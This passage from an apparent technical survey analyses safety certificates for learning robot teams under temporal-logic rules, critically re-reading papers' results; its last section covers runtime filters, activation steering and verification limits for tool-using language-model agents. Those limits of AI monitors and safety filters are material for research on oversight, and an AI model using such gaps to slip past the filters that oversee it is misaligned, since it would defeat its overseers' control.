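Eappen and colleagues report that the learned planner improves the success rate by 65% on average. This is an average of relative gains; the average gain in percentage points is about 24. About half of the 65% comes from the choice task with 32 agents, where the success rate rose from 18.1% to 88.1%. For agents with simpler motion, the relative gain was only 10 to 11%.

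A simpler baseline, in which all 32 agents followed one shared mixed-integer plan, also did well in some tasks. With the shared plan, 63.2% of agents succeeded in visiting the places in order, compared with 61.9% for the learned planner in the same tests. In the repeated-visits task, only 26.4% succeeded with the shared plan, compared with 97.6% for the learned planner.

Neither collision avoidance nor the timed task is guaranteed here. Nobody has verified the trained GCBF+ network, so the GCBF+ theorem doesn't rule out collisions. With 32 agents and the learned planner, between 7.5% and 24% of agents collided, or about two to eight per run. These figures exclude collisions after an agent has finished its plan, when many agents crowd around the same goals.

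The timed task is an optimisation target, and its time windows refer to the order of the waypoints rather than elapsed time. An agent moves on to its next waypoint only after reaching the current one, however long that takes. The plan for visiting three places in order nominally lasts 300 steps, but successful agents took 989 steps on average in teams of eight and 1,278 in teams of 32. A rule to reach the first place in the first third of the plan can therefore count as satisfied even if the agent arrives long after that time has passed.

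The researchers also flew five small drones along trajectories from the planner. They give no success rate for these flights.

### Dividing a joint rule during training

*SafeDiSTL* uses reinforcement learning, penalizing a team for its worst violation and dividing the penalty among the agents according to their influence. It handles rules that no agent can satisfy alone, but Zheng and colleagues test it only on "always" rules, so none of their tasks has a deadline.

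In the first task, three agents push a package past obstacles to a goal, and the package must keep a small distance from every obstacle. The following table compares *SafeDiSTL* with MAPPO-Lagrangian, averaged over six training runs:

| Obstacles | *SafeDiSTL*: rule satisfied | *SafeDiSTL*: rule satisfied and goal reached | MAPPO-Lagrangian: rule satisfied | MAPPO-Lagrangian: rule satisfied and goal reached |
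|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 35.6% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 16.2% | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 17.4% | 3.5% | 21.2% | 2.2% |

The reported improvements of 1.6 to 5.1 times are over a low baseline, as the last column shows. With three obstacles, *SafeDiSTL* broke the rule in more than four out of five runs, slightly more often than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

Zheng and colleagues also trained versions that divided the penalty equally among the agents. With three obstacles, one of these versions satisfied the rule in 70.8% of runs but reached the goal in only 1.7%. Dividing the penalty according to each agent's influence seems to help the agents keep working on the task more than it helps them stay safe.

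In the second task, four agents travel through two narrow passages and must stay connected by radio. The radio range is 3.5 metres, but the rule allows the links that the network needs to be at most 3.325 metres long. The margin covers any movement between two checks, so a run that passes every check was connected the whole time. *SafeDiSTL* reached the goal without breaking the rule in 43.9% of runs and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 32.8%. The abstract reports this difference of 11.1 percentage points as an improvement of 11.1%. The two methods satisfied the connection rule about equally often, in 54.7% and 56.6% of runs respectively.

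In the third task, traffic control, six agents decide how many vehicles may enter a city centre, which must not hold more than about 8,786 at once. *SafeDiSTL* completed 71% as many trips as an unconstrained learner, compared with 48% for MACPO and 42% for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and it almost never exceeded the limit. A version that split the penalty equally among the agents completed 79% and also almost never exceeded the limit, so the improvement over the baselines in this task can't come from splitting the penalty according to influence. It may come from penalizing only increases in the worst violation.

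This method of charging for violations would need changes for rules with a deadline. Under an "always" rule, the worst violation so far can never shrink, so the algorithm can charge each increase when it happens. If two robots have to meet within 10 seconds, their shortfall shrinks as they approach each other and is final only when the time is up. If they are then still 2.4 metres apart, the whole charge of 0.4 falls on the last step. *SafeDiSTL* would divide it according to the robots' influence at that step, even if they missed the deadline because one of them had waited for the first 8 seconds.

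## Combining rules and objectives

A team's task often changes after certification. The operator may change the reward, add a rule or assign several tasks in sequence. How much of the old proof still holds depends on the change and on what the certificate restricts.

### A new reward under an old rule

A certificate stays valid under a new reward if it restricts the actions in each state, whatever policy chooses them. Let B be a barrier function on product states, and call a joint action admissible in state s if the average next value of B after that action is at most B(s). Any joint policy that uses only admissible actions meets the barrier conditions, so it breaks a rule with probability at most B(s₀). This bound does not depend on the reward, which affects only which admissible actions the robots prefer. The Lyapunov inequalities of Chow and colleagues restrict actions in the same way,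 but they limit a cost instead of a probability.

Suppose the signal has flashed, both robots are at their entrances and B is 0.001. If one robot enters and the other waits, the average next value of B is 0.0005. If both wait, B stays at 0.001. If both enter, B becomes 1, so only this choice is inadmissible. A team that has learned to send robot 1 first can therefore learn to send robot 2 first when robot 2's parcels become more valuable, and the old bound still applies.

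A certificate for one trained policy doesn't automatically carry over to a new one, because its inequalities depend on the original policy's transition probabilities. The old Lyapunov function may still work for the new policy, so it is worth checking before searching for another.

Admissibility applies to the joint action. If robot 1 already enters as soon as the signal flashes, and a new reward teaches robot 2 to do the same, they meet on the bridge. The robots must therefore either choose their actions jointly or each choose from a set small enough that every combination is admissible. Contracts between agents can provide such sets.

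A barrier function also permits agents to wait forever, and a reward for saving battery power would make waiting optimal. Adding a ranking supermartingale could rule this out, but then both functions would restrict the same action.

### A new rule beside an old one

Each new rule needs its own monitor, and the product system has to track every combination of monitor states. Ten monitors with three states each give up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. With the bridge's 50 physical states, that makes up to about 2.95 million product states, compared with 150 for one monitor. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026) note in *SpecMAGIC* that the product for a whole team grows exponentially with both the number of agents and the complexity of the specifications.

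For safety specifications, a designer can avoid much of this growth. Breaking one rule fails the whole set, so the designer can merge all combinations in which at least one monitor is in "bad" into a single state. If each of the ten monitors has one bad state and two others, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations remain besides the merged one, so the merged monitor has 1,025 states. If all ten wait for the same flash, they change state together and three states are enough. The merged monitor no longer records which rule failed, which matters if the rules have different limits.

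Another option is to keep a separate certificate for each rule and add the bounds. Suppose B₁ bounds the probability of breaking a bridge rule at 0.011 and B₂ bounds the probability of breaking a new speed limit at 0.02. B₁ + B₂ is at least 1 as soon as the robots break either rule, and until then its average next value never exceeds its current value. It is therefore a barrier function for both rules, and the probability of at least one violation is at most 0.031. This holds even if the violations are not independent. Drift constants also add up. With ten rules at 0.011 each, the total bound is 0.11.

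Adding the certificates B₁ and B₂ requires both to hold for the same joint policy. If B₁ is valid for a policy that crosses quickly and B₂ for one that crosses slowly, their sum proves nothing about either policy. Using separate certificates also reduces the work less than it seems to. Ten functions on 150 product states each are much smaller than one function on 51,250 states, but if the robots' actions depend on all ten monitors, each function has to satisfy its inequalities for every action that the other nine monitors might trigger.

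### When two certificates conflict

Suppose that robot 1 is driving towards a loading dock and controls its speed u directly. It has a deadline, which a timed barrier function b₁ enforces by letting the permitted distance to the dock shrink by 0.7 metres per second. It must also stay at least 2 metres behind a parked cart, so b₂ is the gap to the cart minus 2. Both functions must satisfy (rate of change of b) + b ≥ 0. If b₁ = 0.2 and b₂ = 0.3, the conditions are:

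- (u − 0.7) + 0.2 ≥ 0, so u must be at least 0.5 m/s;
- −u + 0.3 ≥ 0, so u must be at most 0.3 m/s.

The robot can meet either condition alone, but no speed meets both. Both functions are still positive, so the robot has not broken a rule yet, but at least one of the two proofs no longer applies. *Patching Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions for Temporal Logic Specifications with Bounded Controls* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a weakness of controllers that solve an optimisation problem at every step, since conflicting barrier constraints can leave the problem without a solution.

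Sometimes the conflict comes from the certificates rather than the rules. If the gap condition used 2b₂ instead of b₂, it would still keep the robot 2 metres from the cart but would allow up to 0.6 m/s, so the robot could meet both conditions by driving at 0.5 m/s. But the gap would keep shrinking, and the conflict would return in less than a tenth of a second unless the cart moved. The two certificates have to be compatible in every state the robot can reach, not just the present one.

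Joint synthesis avoids the conflict by searching for one function that covers both requirements. Zhou and colleagues do this for a Lyapunov function V, which leads the robot to a target, and a barrier function h, which is at most 1 on the safe set. Everywhere in the safe set except the target, some control within the robot's limits must lower V. On the boundary of the safe set, a single control must lower both V and h. If these conditions hold, the two functions combine into

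W = (1 − β)V + βh,

where the weight β rises smoothly from 0 well inside the safe set to 1 at its boundary. Some control within the limits then lowers W everywhere in the safe set except at the target, so a controller that follows W moves towards the target and never leaves the set.

Joint synthesis makes the search harder and often makes the valid region smaller. The state in the example would be outside this region, so the robot would have to start earlier or farther from the cart. When there are several obstacles, Zhou and colleagues also merge the obstacles' barrier functions into one smooth function, which shrinks the region further, as it does for timed rules. Adding a rule requires repeating at least the compatibility check.

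Giving one constraint priority preserves its guarantee but gives up the guarantee for the other. If the gap has priority, the robot drives at 0.3 m/s, the permitted speed closest to the speed the deadline requires, and b₁ may fall below zero.

Relaxation lets both conditions fail by some amount and minimises a weighted sum of the squared shortfalls. With equal weights, the robot drives at 0.4 m/s. If the gap has nine times the weight of the deadline, it drives at 0.32 m/s. The relaxed problem always has a solution, but neither barrier proof applies to it. *SafeDiSTL* makes a similar compromise during training by combining all margins into one cost and limiting that cost only on average.

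In a team, each agent may face such conflicts. Small-gain conditions combine the agents' certificates for one rule, but with two rules, each agent must satisfy two local inequalities with the same action.

### Tasks in sequence

When one task follows another, the robot switches from one certificate to the next. The switch is sound only if the target of the old certificate lies inside the region where the new one is valid. Suppose one certificate guarantees that robot 1 gets within 1 metre of the bridge entrance, but the certificate for crossing is valid only within 0.8 metres. A robot that stops 0.9 metres away has completed its first task, but no proof covers the second. The designer can fix this by shrinking the target or enlarging the valid region of the crossing certificate.

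Zhou and colleagues build a controller for a whole LTL formula out of such steps. They start with one infinite sequence of labels that satisfies the formula, where each label lists the propositions that are true. The sequence has a finite beginning and a part that repeats forever, such as "start, pick up the key, then alternate between A and B". Each pair of successive labels becomes a task with a starting set, a goal set and a forbidden set. The forbidden set must include any region that would add an unwanted label on the way.

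For each task, the method builds a function W as above, whose valid region is W ≤ 1. It then checks that each goal set lies inside the next task's valid region. In the repeating part, the last goal set must also lie inside the valid region of the first repeated task. A finite number of checks therefore covers an infinite run. An explicit formula calculates the control from W and keeps it within the robot's limits, so the robot doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem as it moves.

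The method follows a fixed sequence instead of an automaton with all its branches, so somebody has to choose beforehand which way to satisfy the formula. For "deliver to A or B", this means choosing A or B. The method also does not fit the signal rule if the signal flashes at random, because the robot cannot control when the label for the flash appears.

The largest test used a simulated robot that could drive in any direction. The robot had to alternate forever between two routes, fetching a key before the gate on each route and avoiding nine obstacles, for a total of 16 tasks. Over 20 starting positions, the controller needed 0.63 milliseconds of computation per step, compared with 2.60 milliseconds for a baseline that solved an optimisation problem at every step. It also used about a sixth as much control energy as the baseline. In another simulation, a spacecraft had to slow its rotation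 while avoiding two forbidden regions, and it succeeded from all 20 starting states.

Zhou and colleagues also flew a small Crazyflie drone along a planned path past three obstacles. They modeled the drone as a point whose velocity changes instantly when planning the path, and the drone's standard controller followed it. The certificate therefore covers the simplified model but not the flight. The method is for a single robot with known equations of motion, and it doesn't use reinforcement learning. It also assumes no random disturbances. With them, the failure probabilities of successive tasks would add up, so 16 tasks with a bound of 0.01 each would have a total bound of 0.16, and an endless loop would have no useful bound.

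### Safety constraints that change with the task

Reinforcement learning can also use a different safety constraint at each stage of a task. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) translates a temporal-logic rule into a deterministic automaton and extracts a safety condition and progress conditions for each automaton state. The safety condition rules out any transition to a state from which the agent can no longer satisfy the rule. The progress conditions list the goals that would move the automaton forward. In the bridge example, the safety condition in "waiting" would be to stay off the bridge until the signal flashes, and in "permitted" it would be not to share the bridge.

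The agent learns two functions of its state and action: one estimates the future reward, and the other estimates the worst future margin of the current and later safety conditions, measured as STL robustness. The agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated worst margin is above zero. To speed up learning, the algorithm also relabels failed attempts as successful attempts to reach the place the agent did reach.

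Manganaris and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. They compared it with the Logical Options Framework, which learns a separate policy for each goal and subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every unsafe step, and with reward machines, which end the episode after a violation. The success rates below are averages over the three robots, with five training runs per robot:

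| Task | Automaton Constrained Q-Learning | Logical Options Framework | Reward machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 94% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Two goals in any order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| One goal, avoiding an obstacle | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| Avoid an obstacle until the first goal, then reach a second | 82% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Repeat two goals, always avoiding an obstacle | 74% | 0% | 0% |

The Logical Options Framework does about as well as the new algorithm when the task has no safety constraint, so the new algorithm's advantage comes mainly from how it handles safety. Training is still unreliable. For the point mass, the success rate on the disappearing-obstacle task was 60% with a standard deviation of 54.8 percentage points, which is what three perfect training runs and two complete failures would give.

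When the researchers replaced the worst margin with a discounted sum of violation costs, success in the tasks with obstacles fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. The main results average 87.5%, rather than 75.4%, on what appear to be the same tasks, but this difference is too small to change the conclusion. The researchers also trained a policy for a robot arm in a storage cabinet. The policy succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and they then ran it on a real arm.

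The algorithm provably converges to the optimal safe policy if there are finitely many states and actions and training continues forever. The robots in the tests have continuous states, so the proof does not cover them. The constraint applies to the expected worst margin, so it permits some violations when outcomes are random. For example, if an action leads to a worst margin of +1 in nine runs out of ten and a violation with a margin of −1 in the tenth, the expected value is 0.8 and the action satisfies the constraint.

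The learned safety function also depends on the reward, because it predicts what happens if the agent takes an action and then follows its current policy, which the reward helped to select. If the reward changes, the agent has to learn both functions again. The algorithm is for a single agent, and its automata cannot express rules such as "eventually stay at the goal forever".

### Several temporal objectives for a team

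*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) presents Almanac, an algorithm for teams with several LTL specifications. Almanac searches for the joint policy that maximises a weighted sum of the probabilities of satisfying each specification, without knowing the transition probabilities. The agents learn on the product of the Markov game with one automaton per specification. The algorithm never builds this product in full, because it needs only the states that the current run visits.

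A weighted sum lets the team trade one rule for another. Suppose a slow joint policy always keeps the no-sharing rule and completes its deliveries with probability 0.5, while a fast one keeps the rule with probability 0.95 and always delivers. With equal weights, the slow policy scores 0.75 and the fast one 0.975. The slow policy scores higher only if the no-sharing rule has more than about 91% of the weight, so choosing the weights raises the same problem as choosing a penalty. Almanac uses a strict priority only to rank speed below the weighted sum. Among joint policies with the same sum, it selects those that satisfy the specifications sooner.

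Almanac turns a specification into a reward using the accepting states of its automaton, which a run visits infinitely often if it satisfies the specification. Each visit earns a reward of 1, and the algorithm discounts by γ only at these visits. Infinitely many visits give a total reward of 1/(1 − γ), and n visits give a fraction 1 − γⁿ of that. If γ is close enough to 1, the joint policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest weighted sum of probabilities.

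Safety specifications need a γ very close to 1. Every step before a violation normally counts as a visit, so a late violation has little effect on the discounted total, as it does under a discounted cost limit. Hammond and colleagues prove that a suitable γ exists, but finding it requires knowledge of the game that the agents don't have.

Almanac provably converges to an optimum, up to an error that depends on how well the policies can represent the necessary updates. The optimum is global if all agents store the same joint policy and share a random seed. If each agent has its own policy, the optimum may be only local, meaning that no agent can improve the result alone. For example, two robots that have to meet for a handover can get stuck apart, since neither gains by going to the meeting place alone.

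The theorem also assumes that, under every joint policy, the team can reach every product state from every other. A monitor that can never leave its "bad" state violates this assumption, unless the restarts between training episodes count as transitions.

Hammond and colleagues generated ten random games for each combination of team size, number of states and number of specifications. They trained the agents for 5,000 episodes and used PRISM to compare the results with the true optimum. Across teams of one to five agents with one or two specifications, the weighted probability differed from the optimum by about 0.2 on average. This is a large error for a safety rule, where the acceptable probability of a violation may be 0.01 or less. PRISM could not handle the largest games within 12 hours and 16 GB of memory, so the comparison for five agents and two specifications stops at 32 states.

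### New tasks and changing opponents

Almanac must be retrained for every new set of specifications. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the task to the policy as an input. Each agent has its own task, written as a finite automaton, which a pretrained network converts into a vector. Each agent's policy uses the vectors for all agents' tasks, so it can help another agent, for example by holding a door open. After each event, the program updates the automata to describe only what remains to be done.

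The team earns the main reward only when all tasks are complete, but each agent also earns a smaller reward for finishing its own. In simulated rooms with doors and buttons, two agents completed 82% of randomly generated team tasks and four agents completed 74%. The automata for these tasks had at most five states, as in training. When the four agents had to reach some places in order while avoiding others, and the automata had up to ten states, they succeeded in only 28% of the tests. The method requires every agent to observe the whole environment, and it covers only tasks that end after finitely many steps.

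*SpecMAGIC* adds requirements that link the agents' tasks, such as "at least three robots must be at the dock at the same time" or "one robot must inspect the area before another enters". Its language can express both bridge rules, though its version of the signal rule also requires the signal to flash eventually. A central planner breaks each specification into short tasks of the form "reach this, avoid that" and samples compatible combinations of them, without building the full product. Guo and colleagues prove that every plan the planner returns satisfies all the specifications, and that the planner finds a plan with probability approaching 1 if one exists. The proof assumes that the agents carry out the plan correctly, but they rely on learned policies, which may fail.

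All these methods train the agents as one cooperating team. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) considers opponents whose behaviour can vary, and writes the objective in strategy logic, which adds "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" to LTL. In its example, a ship has to reach a port without meeting a pirate. No single plan gets the ship past every pirate, because the pirate can wait on whichever route the ship takes. But for every plan of the pirate, the ship has a plan that succeeds. The order of the two phrases also matters for the bridge. If robot 1 must keep the no-sharing rule whatever robot 2 does, it can never enter.

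The agents cannot observe an opponent's strategy directly, so a neural network estimates it from their observations so far, and their policies respond to that estimate. The reward is the robustness of the run up to the current step. In one football task, agents trained to respond to each opponent scored 47 goals in 100 episodes, while agents trained to use one strategy against all opponents scored 12. Against opponents not seen in training, the two groups scored 37 and 14 goals, respectively. In a small combat task, the two groups performed almost equally, with win rates of 99% and 96% against familiar opponents.

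In practice, the method replaces "for every strategy" with an average over a sample of opponents. A ship that escapes three of four pirates scores 0.75, even if it always loses to the fourth. The method also includes a component called a shield, which only removes training data from opponents that act at random and does not block unsafe actions.

None of these methods guarantees safety during training. Almanac's theorem describes what the joint policy converges to after infinitely many updates, and the early policies may break any rule. Automaton Constrained Q-Learning sometimes tries random actions, and its safety estimates can be wrong at first. Yalcinkaya and colleagues' agents learn which places to avoid by entering them and failing the task. Restricting the agents to admissible joint actions would prevent these violations, but it would first require finding a barrier function for the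 whole product system.

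## Checking a learned certificate

Training makes a neural network satisfy the certificate inequalities on sampled states. A proof requires them to hold at every relevant state, so the trained network is only a candidate. If each step has a 0.1% chance of landing where an inequality fails, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 63% chance of reaching such a state. From there, nothing limits how far the function can rise, so the certificate's bound no longer holds.

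Testing more states reduces the possible failure rate only slowly. After 10,000 random states pass, the rate could still be about 0.03%, and a 1,000-step run would then have a 26% chance of meeting a failure. The rate during a run may be higher, because a trained policy doesn't visit states at random. If the fastest route runs along the edge of the safe region, the policy will spend much of its time there.

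### Train, search, repeat

The usual remedy is a loop like the one Zhou and colleagues used for platoons. A learner trains the certificate on samples, often together with the policy, and a verifier searches the whole region for counterexamples. The learner adds these to its data and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier confirms the certificate or time runs out (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*). Abate points out that the learner needs only samples of the system's behaviour, while the verifier uses full knowledge of the model.

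In the example of the robot approaching the stop line, h(x) = −x and the condition is h(x′) ≤ 0.5h(x). The policy halves the distance from 8, 4 and 2 metres, where it has training data, but from 3 metres it moves to 1 metre. The condition requires h to be at most −1.5 there, but it is −1, so the verifier returns x = 3 as a counterexample. The robot has not crossed the line, so the counterexample refutes the certificate but does not show that the robot is unsafe. The learner can train the policy to brake earlier or weaken the condition to h(x′) ≤ 0.3h(x), which the step from 3 metres to 1 metre satisfies.

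The loop may never finish, because a repair in one place can cause a failure in another. *BarrierBench* (2025) notes that safety verification is undecidable even for systems with simple piecewise-constant dynamics, so no program can decide every case, and a timeout does not show whether the system is safe.

### Three kinds of verifier

A constraint solver searches the region for a state that violates any of the certificate's conditions. If it proves that none exists, the certificate holds throughout the region. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear on each piece of the state space where the same neurons are active, but a single layer of 64 ReLU neurons can divide a plane into up to 2,081 pieces and a six-dimensional space into up to 83 million.

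Linear bound propagation bounds the network's output over a small region instead of reasoning about the network exactly. It encloses each neuron's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the layers, which gives a linear upper and lower bound on the whole network. A program can then check a linear inequality by evaluating it at the region's corners. The bounds are loose on large regions. For example, if a ReLU neuron's input ranges from −1 to 3, the upper line allows an output of 0.75 at input 0, where the true output is 0. Splitting the range at 0 makes this neuron's bounds exact.

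Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend this method to continuous time, where the barrier condition also involves the network's slope. They bound the slope and the equations of motion in the same way. On each region, the program either proves the condition, finds a counterexample or reaches no conclusion, in which case it splits the region in two and tries again. They compared it with the constraint solver dReal on identical networks, using a desktop computer with a small graphics card:

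| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not available |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not available |

The new method verified every network and was more than 300 times as fast as dReal where dReal also finished. The largest network took about 16 milliseconds per region, compared with roughly 1 millisecond for a network with two layers of 64 neurons, so network size mainly affects the time per region. The number of regions depends heavily on the system. The networks in the first and last rows are the same size, but the last one needed about 2,100 times as many regions. All these systems had only two to four state variables.

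If the system has a control input, this check proves that some permitted action satisfies the barrier condition at each state, but not that a trained policy chooses that action. The check covers only a bounded box of states. In one test, a drone flies at constant speed and cannot stay inside the box, so the result rules out a collision only until the drone leaves. The method assumes known equations without randomness and checks only that the system avoids a forbidden region.

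For random systems, many verifiers use a grid. They check a stricter inequality at each grid point and use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change, to cover the states in between. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) does this for a function V that must fall on average. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. Moving the state by a distance τ then changes the expected drop in V by at most

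τ · L_V · (1 + L_f(1 + L_π)).

With L_V = L_f = 1 and L_π = 2, this is 4τ, so the expected drop at every grid point must exceed 4τ. The certificates from value functions sometimes guarantee a drop of only about 0.0037 per step. Every state would then have to be within about 0.0009 of a grid point. If each of four state variables ranges over an interval of length 1, the grid needs more than 80 billion points.

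Loose Lipschitz constants increase the computation further. A common method multiplies the constants of the individual layers, so three layers with a constant of 4 each give 64. If the network's true constant is 8, the grid has to be eight times as fine in each direction, which means 4,096 times as many points in four dimensions. More exact methods exist, but *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) describes them as too computationally demanding for its purposes, because the loop has to recompute the constants several times in each round.

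Checking a certificate gets harder as the team grows. With four state variables per robot and ten grid values per variable, a grid check needs 10⁴ points for one robot, 10⁸ for two and 10⁴⁰ for ten. Bound propagation can use large regions where the inequality holds by a wide margin, but the number of regions can still grow exponentially with the number of robots. A local certificate has fewer inputs than one for the whole team, but a graph barrier function like the one in GCBF+ may still have far more than four inputs.

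### Checking only the states ahead

A single run visits a tiny part of the state space. If a grid over a six-dimensional unit cube needs 10⁶ points, a grid with the same spacing along a path of length 1 needs only about 10. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu therefore check the certificate while the system runs. At each observation, their program computes all the states the system could reach within a certain time, given its equations and the limits on its control inputs. It then verifies the certificate in that region, without access to the policy.

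If observations are ε seconds apart and a fail-safe manoeuvre takes h seconds, the program must check 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish each check before the next observation. For example, a robot that takes 2 seconds to brake and reports its position every 0.1 seconds must be checked 2.2 seconds ahead. If the check passes, the certificate condition holds along the run for at least the next h seconds. If it fails, some state in the region violates the condition, but the run might never have reached that state.

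The test simulated one satellite approaching another, with six state variables. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for four such layers. For eight layers of 16 neurons, it had not produced a result after two hours. The runtime check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the satellite had 100 milliseconds between control decisions.

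For an invalid certificate with 16 layers, the program raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead and in 181 with a 20-second lookahead. The guarantee also requires every check to finish on time, so a short average check time is not enough. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks can take longer near the edge of the certified region, and that a fail-safe there may act too late. With several agents, the reachable region has to account for every combination of their actions.

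### Gathering evidence from a random system

When motion is random, a single rise in V doesn't show that the certificate is wrong, because the inequality limits only the average change. The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore accumulates evidence over a whole run. It observes the state at fixed intervals and needs only limits on how V can change, not the equations of motion. It compares each change in V with the change the certificate permits on average, and turns the difference into a score of at least −1. If the inequality holds, the average score is at most zero.

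The monitor then uses the scores to update a betting wealth, which starts at 1. After each score, it multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ × score, where the stake λ is between 0 and 1. It raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. As long as the inequality holds, the wealth is a non-negative supermartingale, so by the same argument as for barrier certificates, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/20, or 5%, however long the run lasts.

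In one of the paper's examples, a robot climbing a hill either moves 0.01 forward or slips 0.01 back at each step. The certificate is the robot's distance to the target, under the assumption that the robot slips with probability 0.25. A slip scores 0.75 and a forward move −0.25. With a stake of 0.2, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and a forward move by 0.95. The wealth typically reaches 20 after about 70 steps if the robot actually slips half the time, and after about 500 steps if it slips 30% of the time.

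Giacobbe and colleagues also bound the delay before an alarm. If the average score stays at 0.05 or more and the monitor has its full wealth on a suitable stake, it raises an alarm within about 19,200 observations with 95% probability.

The monitor ran 50 times per setting in simulations where each system changed after certification. When a building lost 12% of its heating, the best version of the monitor, which gives more weight to past scores from nearby states, detected the problem in every run, with a median delay of 732 observations. Two versions that did not use location never detected it. In a system of water tanks, the best version raised an alarm in 34 of the 50 runs, with a median delay of 28,507 observations, or nearly eight hours at one observation per second. In another test, a controller weakened by 5% violated the inequality at every step, but no version detected this in more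 than 19 of the 50 runs.

The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate still holds. An alarm strongly suggests that the inequality has failed, but it may come after a rule violation. In the bridge certificate, B stays level or falls until a robot breaks a rule, then jumps to 1. Every score before the violation is zero or negative, so the monitor can't warn in advance that the robots are misreading the signal more often than expected. The monitor is more useful for certificates whose values rise gradually before a failure.

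The experiments did not involve teams of agents. In principle, if a team's certificate is a sum of local functions, each agent could send the monitor one number per step, although the version that uses location would also need the agents' states.

### What every proof takes for granted

A verifier proves a statement about the model it receives. If the model assumes a dry road, the proof does not cover a robot that skids on a wet one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments* (Delgrange, 2026) argues that methods for learning neural certificates need an accurate model or known dynamics, or else do not scale to large domains. For a team, the model also includes the other agents' policies. Runtime monitoring can detect some errors in the model, but only after the system has run for a while.

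The proof also assumes that the propositions are evaluated correctly. The monitor for the signal rule takes as input whether the signal is flashing. If the robot and the monitor use the same camera and a reflection triggers a false detection of the flashing signal, the monitor moves to "permitted" as the robot enters the bridge and records no violation. A designer can include such errors in the model, but must then estimate how often they happen.

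The formula also has to express what the designer meant. The signal rule requires nothing after the first flash, so even with a correct proof, the robots could flash once and then cross all day. A designer who wanted a new flash before every crossing would need a different formula. Delgrange proposes that language models could translate goals into temporal logic and write programs that model the environment, and a verifier would check the two against each other. This could expose inconsistencies, but it wouldn't catch errors that leave the model and formula consistent.

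### Language-model agents

These assumptions are especially hard to meet for an agent that uses a language model to call software tools. Its state includes the whole transcript so far, and no sensor detects whether it has leaked a secret. The works below apply related certificates to language models, but none trains a Lyapunov function for a team of such agents.

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) replace the transcript with a few yes-or-no facts, such as "has write access", and place a filter between one agent and its tools. They use logs to estimate how likely each tool call is to lead to each new state. They then compute an upper bound on the probability that any agent behind the filter causes irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps. The bound acts like a barrier function because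 its expected value never rises when the agent takes a permitted action. Tests with seven controllers, six of them based on language models, produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. If these episodes were independent draws from one process, the true rate of unsafe outcomes could still be as high as about 0.3%.

An engineer must choose facts that capture everything relevant to the next state, and must list every possible outcome of each call, because leaving one out breaks the guarantee. If what happens next differs by 0.01 (in the paper's measure) between transcripts with the same facts, the bound can rise by 0.1 over 20 steps.

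Logs alone rarely give a tight bound. Suppose there are 100 combinations of facts and calls, each call has three possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the bound should hold with 95% confidence. If 1,000 records of a call show no harm, the method still has to allow for a harm probability of about 7%. To keep the total risk near 1% over 20 such calls, this would have to fall to 0.05%, which would take about 19 million records. In practice, the bound is therefore useful only if the engineer can rule out harm for most calls.

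*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier functions to a language model's activations as it generates text, pushing them back if they leave a learned safe region. The method reduced harmful responses to adversarial prompts, but its guarantee depends on whether the learned region matches what is actually safe. The training labels are coarse because they mark every word of a harmful response as unsafe, even a harmless opening. The method also requires direct control of the activations and does not cover the effects of tool calls.

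Statistical certificates have similar limits. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) bounds the probability that an AI agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts, but warns that the bounds depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that no algorithm can decide for every tool-using agent whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting memory and running time makes the problem decidable, but it remains intractable in general. These results do not rule out a proof for a particular agent with a restricted set of tools, just as the undecidability of physical safety does not prevent proofs for particular robots. Franco and Gershenson also conclude that agents proven safe individually can be unsafe together, so proving each language-model agent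 safe would not be enough to certify a team.

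## Shielding and its cost as agents are added

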